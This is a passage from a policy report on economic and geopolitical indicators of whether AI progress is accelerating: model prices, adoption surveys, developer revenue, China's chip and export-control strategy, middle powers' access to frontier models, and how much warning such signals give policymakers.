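Prices would fall quickly in both fast and slow futures, because even in a slow one companies would copy each other's methods, buy better chips and compete for customers. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a fixed level of capability would fall roughly tenfold a year in 90 per cent of fast futures and 80 per cent of slow ones. A government that saw such a fall would raise its estimate of the chance of a fast future from 30 per cent to about 33 per cent.

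A steeper fall in prices would be more informative, especially if better algorithms caused it. Algorithms are a product of AI research, so they should improve faster if AI speeds that research up. If the pace doubled, for example, the 3.2-fold annual gain on GPQA Diamond would become about tenfold. But the estimates are so imprecise that the change might not be detectable even with 19 months of data from before it and 19 months from after, which is far too slow to give warning of a fast world.

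Prices in 2026 show how a short series can mislead. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July, with an interval from a 17 per cent drop to a 32 per cent rise. METR found that, over roughly the same period, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. One possible reason prices did not fall is that few cheap new models arrived in those months. Most of the index's decline comes in sudden steps when such models appear, and February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline. Another possible reason is that strong demand for chips held prices up. If so, rapid AI progress might slow the fall in prices for a time, which would make the indicator even harder to interpret.

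Low running costs could also help to cause a fast world. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computing could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers once models match human experts. If better algorithms then cut the computing needed for the same work to a third, the same chips could run 60 million. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief*, which covers agents of every kind worldwide, is nearly 2 billion, provided that they run on cheap models. How much this would speed up research depends on whether so many agents would leave enough computing for experiments.

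### Premiums, rationing and scarce chips

The price buyers will pay for the best model may be a better indicator than the price they pay for an old capability. A large and lasting premium would suggest that the best model does valuable work that rivals cannot yet match. So far the premium has been erratic. Du compared the price of reasoning models, then the newest kind, with the average price of other models. Reasoning models cost 83 times as much in the third quarter of 2024. In early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was released at about half the average price, and by the next quarter o3 was selling at 23 times the average. Du takes R1's low price as proof that the premium came from market power, not cost. But R1 was a different and probably more efficient model, so its price is weak evidence of what OpenAI's models cost to run.

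Broader measures don't settle whether the premium is growing. In Zhu's data, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 3.5 times as much at the start of the period and 1.9 times as much at the end. When Zhu excluded six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the premium instead rose from 1.3 to 1.6 times. An automated analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), found that closed models were priced at a median of 5.6 times open-weight ones, with no measurable change since 2023. However, its margin of error runs from a 23 per cent annual fall to an 86 per cent annual rise, and it pools all closed models, most of which are far from the frontier. Even a clear premium would be better evidence of how hard the best model is to copy than of how fast AI is progressing.

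Rationing could be a stronger sign than prices, because a developer with too few chips to serve everyone can impose usage limits or waiting lists without changing its list price, and a price index would miss the shortage. Severe rationing of the best models seems more likely in a fast world, where customers and researchers would want far more computing. But a developer may also restrict a model because it is dangerous, or because a data centre opened late. There is very little public evidence on rationing. Nobody seems to count waiting lists, usage caps or refused orders regularly, although governments could start by asking their own agencies and large cloud customers.

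The most telling sign would be a developer turning away paying customers to keep chips for its own research. If a customer would pay, say, $3 for an hour on a chip, a company that uses the hour for research instead must expect at least that much benefit from it. This choice would show only what the company believes, which could be wrong, but it might come months before any faster progress appeared in public models.

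Nothing published so far shows this happening. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply, but that could just reflect the company's growth. A government would need to know how the company divides its computing power and which orders it has refused, and developers have little reason to publish either.

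## What do adoption, revenue and economic output show?

Cheap AI does little for an economy until people use it. By the middle of 2026, nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people and about a fifth of American firms were using AI, though much of that use was light. A government can use figures like these to judge whether an adoption policy is working and how much the country still has to gain from adoption. They give poor early warning of a world where AI advances quickly, because AI could speed up research inside a few laboratories long before it changed what most firms do, let alone national output.

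### Who counts as a user

Microsoft publishes the broadest adoption figures, which estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product, such as ChatGPT, during a given period. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter. The next edition came out in September and covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gives that edition's main results.

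| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |

Microsoft estimates AI adoption from its software's records of visits to AI websites, mainly on Windows computers, rather than from surveys. It scales up the counts to allow for phones, other operating systems, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that a single visit to any of 19 tools counts as use, so a student who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as an engineer who uses Claude all day. A companion page, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), notes that the measure leaves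 out AI features inside other software. The estimates are also less certain for parts of China, which makes Chinese and American adoption harder to compare.

Estimates of AI adoption in the US depend heavily on the survey question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025.

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
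| Workers who use generative AI for work at all | 41% |
| Workers who used it for work at least once in the past week | 35% |
| Workers who used it for work daily in the past week | 12% |
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI, according to executives | 78% |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census Bureau's survey of firms by employment, which raises the adoption rate from 18 to 32 per cent. On that evidence, firm size accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78 per cent. Weighting raises the rate because firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they employ 56 per cent of the workers despite making up only 0.9 per cent of American firms. Allen thinks that size explains much of the gap, but most of the other 46 points probably come from the wording of the questions and who answers them, since senior executives may feel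 pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

Survey wording alone can have a large effect on measured adoption. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any business function", and the share of manufacturers that said yes rose from roughly 5 to 12 per cent. An official who joined the two series would mistake the change in wording for a jump in adoption.

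Firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. The new version of the survey covers 15 business functions, and Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of adopters used AI in three or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of firms used it to help with tasks, and only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs. By August 2026, more than a third of the largest firms and roughly a fifth of the smallest used AI, according to Poleg's charts of the Census data.

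A count of users also doesn't show when people and firms start to use AI more heavily. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the number of customers paying by usage for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew by more than 75 per cent in the quarter to September. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) reports that the number of daily Copilot users grew more than fivefold. These figures suggest that intensity of use is growing much faster than the number of users, though companies choose which numbers to announce to investors, and growth like this can start from a small base.

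### An S-curve with no visible top

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. Few people use them at first, growth is fastest around the midpoint, and it slows as the supply of new users runs out. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share using AI = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the final level of adoption, k is the speed of spread, and m is the date by which half of the eventual users have started. In the early years, fast spread to a low final level can look almost the same as slow spread to a high one.

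The next table shows three such curves fitted to Microsoft's global figures. Each passes through 16.3 per cent at the end of 2025 and 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. For the first quarter of 2026, they give 17.5 or 17.6 per cent, close to Microsoft's 17.8.

| Final level | Speed (k, per year) | Second quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2028 | Second quarter of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
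| 25% | 0.96 | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 24% | 30% | 42% |
| 90% | 0.35 | 25% | 31% | 55% |

By 2028 a government could probably rule out the lowest curve. It still could not tell whether half the world or nearly all of it would eventually use AI, because those two curves would be about one or two points apart, and a small change in Microsoft's method could move the figure that much.

Adoption can reach a very high level in a rich country whose government promotes AI. In the United Arab Emirates, it passed 70 per cent and still rose by three points in a quarter. Poorer countries may level off much lower until more of their people have reliable electricity and internet access. A better model may also raise the final level by attracting people who had no use for the previous one. AI research could therefore become several times faster in 2027 while adoption followed the middle curve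 for a year or more.

### Revenue

Revenue partly makes up for what user counts miss, because heavy users generally pay more. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it is also the hardest indicator to game, since customers have to pay. In spring 2026, he estimated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026.

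Todd warns that this apparent acceleration may come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Anthropic did grow much faster than its own trend in the first three months of 2026, when its revenue tripled, an annual rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, because there were not enough chips to serve so many new customers.

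Reports about OpenAI in late 2026 were much less impressive. In September, news outlets widely put its annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that the $70 billion figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figure does. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

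Companies can count revenue in different ways, even if it may be hard to fake. Comparing September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would make it look as if OpenAI had lost more than a quarter of its business. Two flat months at one company are also weak evidence about total demand, because its customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google.

OpenAI's costs are another reason for caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in, and could not grow like this without investors willing to cover the difference. The loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its services for less than they cost to run, because some of the money presumably went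 into developing new models.

Revenue could easily grow fast in a slow world, since a very useful product can sell well without speeding up its own development. In a fast world, revenue might stall at the crucial time if a laboratory kept scarce chips for its own research.

### From more code to more output

AI should affect output first in software. Developers uploaded code changes 78 per cent more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Microsoft's diffusion report. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

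Amdahl's law is one possible explanation. If writing code made up 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times faster without changing the rest, developers would produce 30 per cent more releases. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. But some developers may have put the extra code into larger releases or unpublished internal tools, so a count of releases may understate the gain.

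Evidence from other firms is hard to interpret. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly tended to perform better, but this may be because well-run firms adopt new tools sooner. Firms that built AI into their business functions also tended to have falling employment. In software, by contrast, Microsoft counted about 4 per cent more American developers in March 2026 than a year before, so the increase in new code had not yet reduced developer employment.

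National output responds later still, partly because AI companies are small relative to the economy. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so OpenAI's $50 billion in sales would be about a sixth of 1 per cent of that even if all its customers were American. If its sales tripled within a year, the extra $100 billion would be a third of 1 per cent, which a change in interest rates or oil prices could easily hide. Customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it, but much of that gain comes only after they reorganise their work.

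### Would output move before the decisive moment?

Among people who expect AI to cause explosive economic growth, there is a long-running dispute about whether economic data would show it coming. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks they would. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. In another version of the same idea, world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 per cent a year, against the usual 3 per cent or so, and no finance ministry could overlook that. (Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", but only by comparison with something more abrupt. It would be a very fast world.)

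In 2023 Christiano argued that AI revenue was already evidence for his view that takeoff will be gradual. Suppose that people who expect an abrupt takeoff think AI's annual revenue by then is equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion. They would give revenue a one in three chance of reaching $100 billion, because two of the six ranges lie above that level. If the gradual view always implied at least $100 billion, reaching it would give a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a gradual takeoff over an abrupt one. OpenAI's $50 billion alone would give a ratio of 2.6.

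This calculation depends on a guess about what the other side expected. Someone who believes in an abrupt takeoff may always have expected AI to earn many billions before the takeoff, as other useful software does, and then the ratio is close to 1. The bigger problem for a government is that Christiano was comparing two kinds of fast world, so his argument isn't evidence about whether the world will be fast or slow.

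In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disputes the link between economic output and danger from AI. He thinks forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both growth in output and the point of no return, but he sees no strong reason for them to happen at the same time. AI may have to be cheaper than human workers to speed up the whole economy, and companies would need time to design new products and build factories. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to put one political faction in control.

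Kokotajlo also describes a cold war in which the great powers hoard their best AI instead of selling it. Economic output would then stay normal while the most important systems improved out of public view, so a strict frontier-first policy could make economic data a worse guide to AI progress.

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He concedes that the comparison is far from perfect, and that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years later. His argument requires only that it could come first, and it seems right that it could.

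Normal economic growth should therefore reassure a government very little. If, for illustration, growth next year would be normal in 95 per cent of fast futures and 99 per cent of slow ones, a government that saw normal growth would lower its estimate of the chance of a fast future only from 30 per cent to 29 per cent.

Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* traces much of the disagreement to how fast physical technology would improve once AI could do all of scientists' intellectual work. On one view, AI first improves itself for months through software alone, while batteries, robots and materials advance at about their old pace. Centuries' worth of new technology then follow very quickly. On the other view, AI can keep accelerating only if it also automates physical work such as making chips, so industry changes visibly before AI can fully replace scientists. Economic output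 would give useful warning only if the second view is right, so an official who relies on it is assuming an answer to one of the main points in dispute.

### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a different reason for economic effects to lag behind capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it will end in superintelligence.

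Much of the evidence on adoption supports them. Singapore ranks second in the world on Microsoft's measure. There, 78 per cent of AI users see an urgent need to adapt, but only 24 per cent think their leaders are clearly aligned on an AI strategy, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). The small rise in software releases also fits, since someone still has to decide what to build and persuade people to use it.

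Kokotajlo could accept nearly all of this, because slow deployment is one of his reasons for expecting output to lag. He and Kapoor's group differ more over what could happen during the delay. If a small group with a very capable system can achieve little without large organisations' cooperation, slow institutions postpone a country's gains but also give it time to prepare. Such dependence is plausible for manufacturing or medicine, but much less so for cyber attacks, which need only a few specialists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which would be worth doing on either view.

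### Judging an adoption policy

Adoption data are far more useful to a government that has already chosen to promote adoption, because they show where use is low. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* puts usage at 32.9 per cent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 per cent in rural ones. In May 2026 about 40 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14 per cent of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A low figure is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that greater adoption would bring a large gain, since a corner shop may have less use for AI than a publisher.

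Rising adoption doesn't prove that a policy worked, because adoption would probably have risen without it. Firms' forecasts provide a rough baseline. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), compares their answers with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 per cent, but it grew by 14 per cent. By late 2025 the forecasts were much more accurate. TechInformed reports that just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were.

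If a government launched a training programme and adoption was then well above firms' forecasts, the programme might have caused part of the difference. A better test would be to offer the programme in some regions a year before others and compare their adoption rates.

A ministry can raise the number of people who have tried a chatbot by handing out free subscriptions, with little effect on how anyone works. Daily use at work is harder to inflate and, at 12 per cent of American workers in late 2025, had far more room to grow. The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI tracks more closely still the reorganisation that Ding expects the gains to depend on. A government can measure results directly in the services it runs, for example by timing how long a hospital takes to report on a scan or a planning office takes to issue a permit.

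## Do the same indicators matter equally to every state?

The same indicators do not matter equally to every state, because the best response to the same evidence depends on how much computing power a country has and who supplies its AI. For example, if AI research is speeding up, the United States has more reason to spend on the frontier, while Canada has less reason to try to build a frontier model of its own. The leading state, its main rival and a country with no frontier developer should therefore watch somewhat different indicators.

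### Why Washington has to watch Beijing

An American official needs to know how fast AI is progressing and whether China is racing for the frontier, one of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions. China's aims matter because they change how much harm each mistake would do. As before, the United States should switch to frontier-first when the chance of a fast world passes W / (W + M), where M is the harm from missing a fast world and W is the harm from a false alarm.

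Suppose, for illustration, that M equals W if China isn't racing but is three times W if it is, because China could then reach the most powerful systems first. The switching point is 50 per cent if China isn't racing and 25 per cent if it is. An official who puts the chance of a fast world at 30 per cent should go frontier-first once the chance that China is racing passes two in three. News about Chinese policy could therefore change American strategy even without new evidence about the speed of AI.

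China's choices can also raise W. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, warns that an all-out American sprint toward human-level AI could mean scaling back or scrapping a new fighter aircraft or attack submarine. If human-level AI then failed to arrive, China could cement its industrial dominance. That danger is greatest if China has spent those years spreading AI through its factories, so signs that China is putting adoption first give Washington reason to demand stronger evidence before it switches.

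In August 2025, Webster recommended preparing for a long competition while keeping the ability to speed up. He thought human-level AI was unlikely in the near term. METR's findings at Anthropic make that harder to assume now, but they also make the ability to speed up more valuable.

If China raced to the frontier, that could be weak evidence of fast AI progress, because the Chinese government may see results from Chinese laboratories that outsiders don't. But China might be racing only because the United States was. In that case, its decision would be a reaction to American policy and wouldn't give American officials independent confirmation that progress is fast.

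### What outsiders can see of China's strategy

Chinese policy mostly favours adoption. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards artificial general intelligence. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted such systems were close, and that its top leaders had not made them a national target. They saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. When Chinese developers produced strong models, the government promoted their use through its AI+ Initiative.

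Chinese developers also earn less than the leading American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 per cent of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue is only a rough guide to frontier spending, because a parent company or the state can also provide funding.

The gap in computing power is wide too. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of the site's Huawei Ascend chips at 81,000 H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick). Colossus 2 would therefore have nearly 1.2 million. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, or 12 per cent of Colossus 2's current capacity.

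Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of seven to one, compared with 14 to one for the two data centres. But large training runs need large sites, so the single-site comparison still matters. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of around 2 million H100 equivalents. To match Colossus 2, China would have had to put more than half of that at one site.

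Some Chinese companies are training models on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim, among others. The model's size doesn't show that it is good, but if the claim is true, Chinese firms can run large training jobs without Nvidia chips.

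The newest evidence is China's proposal, on 16 October 2026, to control exports of 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would completely ban exports of some technology, including the core of large models trained on sensitive state data and some methods of designing advanced AI chips.

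The draft is milder than an idea officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July, which was to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that six days after the draft appeared, an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

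All this could mean that China is content to follow the frontier and make money from AI, or that it would race if it had the chips.

| Observation | If China prefers to follow and commercialise | If China would race but can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy promotes AI across the economy | Adoption is the goal | Adoption brings in revenue until more chips arrive |
| Chinese firms rely on smuggled chips | They need them to serve customers | They need them for training |
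| Developers publish strong open-weight models | Free models win users abroad | Free models buy influence while China is behind |
| Draft controls cover AI models and chip design | Beijing is protecting valuable exports | Beijing is preparing to keep its best systems at home |

None of these observations distinguishes well between a country that can't race and one that doesn't want to. Webster also mentions China specialist Julian Gewirtz's suggestion that Beijing may be secretly committed to reaching human-level AI first. Public policy documents can't rule that out.

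A better test would be what China did with a large supply of good chips. The Trump administration relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips in 2025 because it feared that a shortage would only help Huawei, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). If most of them went to two or three vast training sites with priority access to electricity, that would be strong evidence that China wanted to race, while sending them to cloud providers that serve factories and foreign customers would strongly suggest that it preferred to commercialise. But if China did want to race, this test would give it the chips it needed.

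The public evidence so far fits the commercial account slightly better, because Beijing's draft does not restrict Chinese companies from selling answers to foreign customers. Those sales can use scarce computing power, which a government determined to race would probably want for research.

### The same readings in Beijing

For China, evidence of accelerating progress would be bad news with no obvious remedy. A frontier-first strategy might simply fail for lack of chips. If it would avoid the loss M only with probability s, the switching point becomes

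p* = W / (W + sM)

If both mistakes are equally harmful and the chance of success is one in four, the threshold p* is 80 per cent instead of 50. Evidence that raised both governments' estimates of the probability of a fast world to 60 per cent would then justify a switch for Washington but not for Beijing.

China's chances depend heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Combined, these gaps would leave Huawei's output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking their logic circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030.

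A slow world therefore suits China much better. It could spread AI through its economy now while building up its chip industry, and the new designs would still arrive in time to matter. They would arrive too late if the decisive years come before 2030.

Chinese officials should pay particular attention to whether AI research needs large experiments. If small ones are enough, China's chip shortage matters less, and the country has plenty of talent to design them. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers. But this advantage would shrink as laboratories automated their research, because automated researchers need chips too.

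Evidence of a fast world could also make China more eager to negotiate, since a country that expects to lose a race has the most to gain from limits on it. AsiaOne reports that the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026. Neither measure limits training runs, and Washington may be least willing to accept limits when its lead is growing fastest.

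### Countries without a frontier developer

A middle power has very little chance of reaching the frontier alone. If that chance is one in fifty and the two mistakes are equally bad, the formula gives a switching point of 98 per cent. Segal adds that if AI systems become able to improve themselves rapidly, middle powers will never catch up. Evidence of a fast world therefore strengthens the case for an American frontier programme but weakens the case for a Canadian one.

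For such a country, a frontier-first strategy usually means securing access to other countries' best models, sharing computing power with allies, or joining a coalition that the leader can't easily ignore. Most of these measures cost far less than building a frontier model, and they can be worthwhile even if a fast world is unlikely.

Canada's strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026, aims to increase adoption and protect the country against losing access to AI. The industry ministry ISED's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises faster adoption by small firms, large computing sites under Canadian control, and government purchases from Canadian AI companies. An announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also includes plans to work with trusted allies on research, talent, computing and procurement, partly through a new Sovereign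 Technology Alliance. Carney warned that "AI could be weaponised against us" if Canada kept relying on technology it did not own, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*.

Eight days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch both off for every customer, including Americans, to comply. Anthropic's other models stayed available. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that Mythos returned to some American companies on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the curbs on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according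 to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

Reiners thinks European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown. He says Washington was reacting hastily to a reported way around Fable's safeguards, and export controls were the only tool it had. He is probably right about the motive, but a Canadian hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it for 19 days anyway, and the Commerce Department can still withdraw access, as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out.

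This suggests that a middle power should track how long each new frontier model takes to reach foreign customers after its American release, and which customers get it. A longer delay would be weak evidence about the speed of progress, since a security scare can cause one whether progress is fast or slow, but it would still be a good reason to arrange alternatives.

The terms of access matter as much as the delay. In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an alliance around AI supply chains. Reiners reports that the EU received informal guarantees that it would not have to copy American chip controls. It received none on future access to American chips or models, the main request of its most senior digital official. A written guarantee with a notice period would be more reassuring than friendly statements, especially if it held through the next security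 scare.

A country's own computing power is only a partial substitute for access to frontier models. Canada plans a public supercomputer, but it could not have run Fable on it in June, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. Canada could run open-weight models, but most of the best ones are Chinese, so the supercomputer's value depends partly on decisions made in Beijing.

China's draft rules are fairly reassuring on this point because they exempt technology that is already public and promise simpler licensing for open-source exports. A more useful indicator will be whether Chinese developers keep publishing models close to their best ones once the final rules are in force. Supply could also shrink if importing countries restrict entry. Trivium China, a research firm, described Beijing as moving to restrict the spread of its open models abroad just as Washington moved to restrict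 their entry.

Middle powers can seek better terms in different ways. The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with Washington and became the first international partner in Stargate, a large American data-centre project. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that it did so from a position of strength. Canada and the EU are instead considering closer cooperation to improve their bargaining position. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) supports the collective approach because no middle power alone can match the United States or China. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes building coalitions around complementary strengths.

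These choices call for different indicators. The Emirates should watch whether the chips and models it expects arrive on time. Canada has 12 international partnerships on AI, but the number of agreements is weak evidence of whether partners would help in a crisis. The computing time they actually share would be better evidence, as would their response if Washington offered one member a private deal.

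### One reading, different responses

The table shows which way the same news could push each of the three countries. How far a government should go depends on how strong the evidence is.

| Reading | United States | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up sharply | Put more into the frontier | Seek chips, or an agreement on limits | Secure access before terms get worse |
| Research turns out to need little computing | Rely less on chip controls | Consider racing with the chips it has | Look again at building a model with allies |
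| Washington delays foreign releases | Weigh security against lost customers | Sell to the customers left waiting | Turn to open-weight models and other suppliers |

A change in the lag between open-weight and closed models can push two countries toward opposite strategies. Suppose the lag grew from five months to ten because copying had become harder. An American lead would last longer, which would strengthen the US case for a frontier-first strategy. Canada would find it harder to get near the frontier by building on open models, so it would have more reason to give up on a national frontier model, buy access to closed ones and concentrate on using them well.

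The cause of the longer lag matters more to the United States than to Canada. If the Chinese government had told companies to keep their best model weights in China, the American lead would be no more secure than before, but Canada would still need other suppliers.

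## Do the indicators give warning early enough for policy to respond?

The indicators of 2025 and 2026 gave enough warning for measures that take a few months, such as an export rule, but not for most that take a year or more. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had sped up 13 months earlier, in October 2025. Earlier signals were too ambiguous to justify an expensive response on their own.

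### How much time a signal leaves

Usable warning is the time a government has left to make up its mind. The deadline and the delay in this formula both run from the moment progress speeds up:

usable warning = time until the policy must be in force − delay before the indicator is public − the policy's lead time

Suppose a policy takes 12 months to put in place and a country needs it 24 months after AI progress speeds up. The government then has to decide within 12 months of the speed-up. A signal that becomes public after three months leaves nine months to decide, but one that becomes public after 13 months comes a month too late.

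Nine months is a short time for a legislature to act. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, in June 2025. The governor signed it six months later, in December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The deadline is the hardest part of the formula to estimate because it depends on whether an acceleration compounds. If the country needed its policy in place in 18 months instead of 24, the three-month signal would leave only three months to decide.

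### How long policies take

Export rules take effect quickly. The US Commerce Department issued broad controls on chip sales to China on 7 October 2022, and all of them were in force two weeks later. The short-lived worldwide rules of January 2025 gave companies 120 days to comply. But the rules take longer to limit a rival than to come into force, because a ban doesn't remove the chips the rival already has.

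Securing model developers takes longer. Within weeks, a laboratory can cut the number of people with access to its model weights, but protecting the weights from the most capable states is much harder. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that this would take significantly more investment over the coming years.

A large data centre takes two to three years to build, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), and a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. Some developers are much faster. In 2024 xAI had its first Colossus site running in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. Chip factories take longer than data centres. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

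Adoption programmes vary widely in how long they take. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave federal agencies 180 days to write AI strategies and a year to put safeguards on their riskiest uses of AI. Two months later the British government announced a plan to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Even a long training programme does some good from its first month, whereas a chip factory makes no chips until it is built.

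The table keeps the 24-month deadline and compares signals that become public after three, 10 and 13 months. It assumes that the data centre takes 30 months and that grid power is available.

| Measure | Lead time | Signal after 3 months | Signal after 10 months | Signal after 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule with 120 days' notice | 4 months | 17 months to decide | 10 months to decide | 7 months to decide |
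| Law like New York's, once signed | 12 months | 9 months to decide | 2 months to decide | 1 month late |
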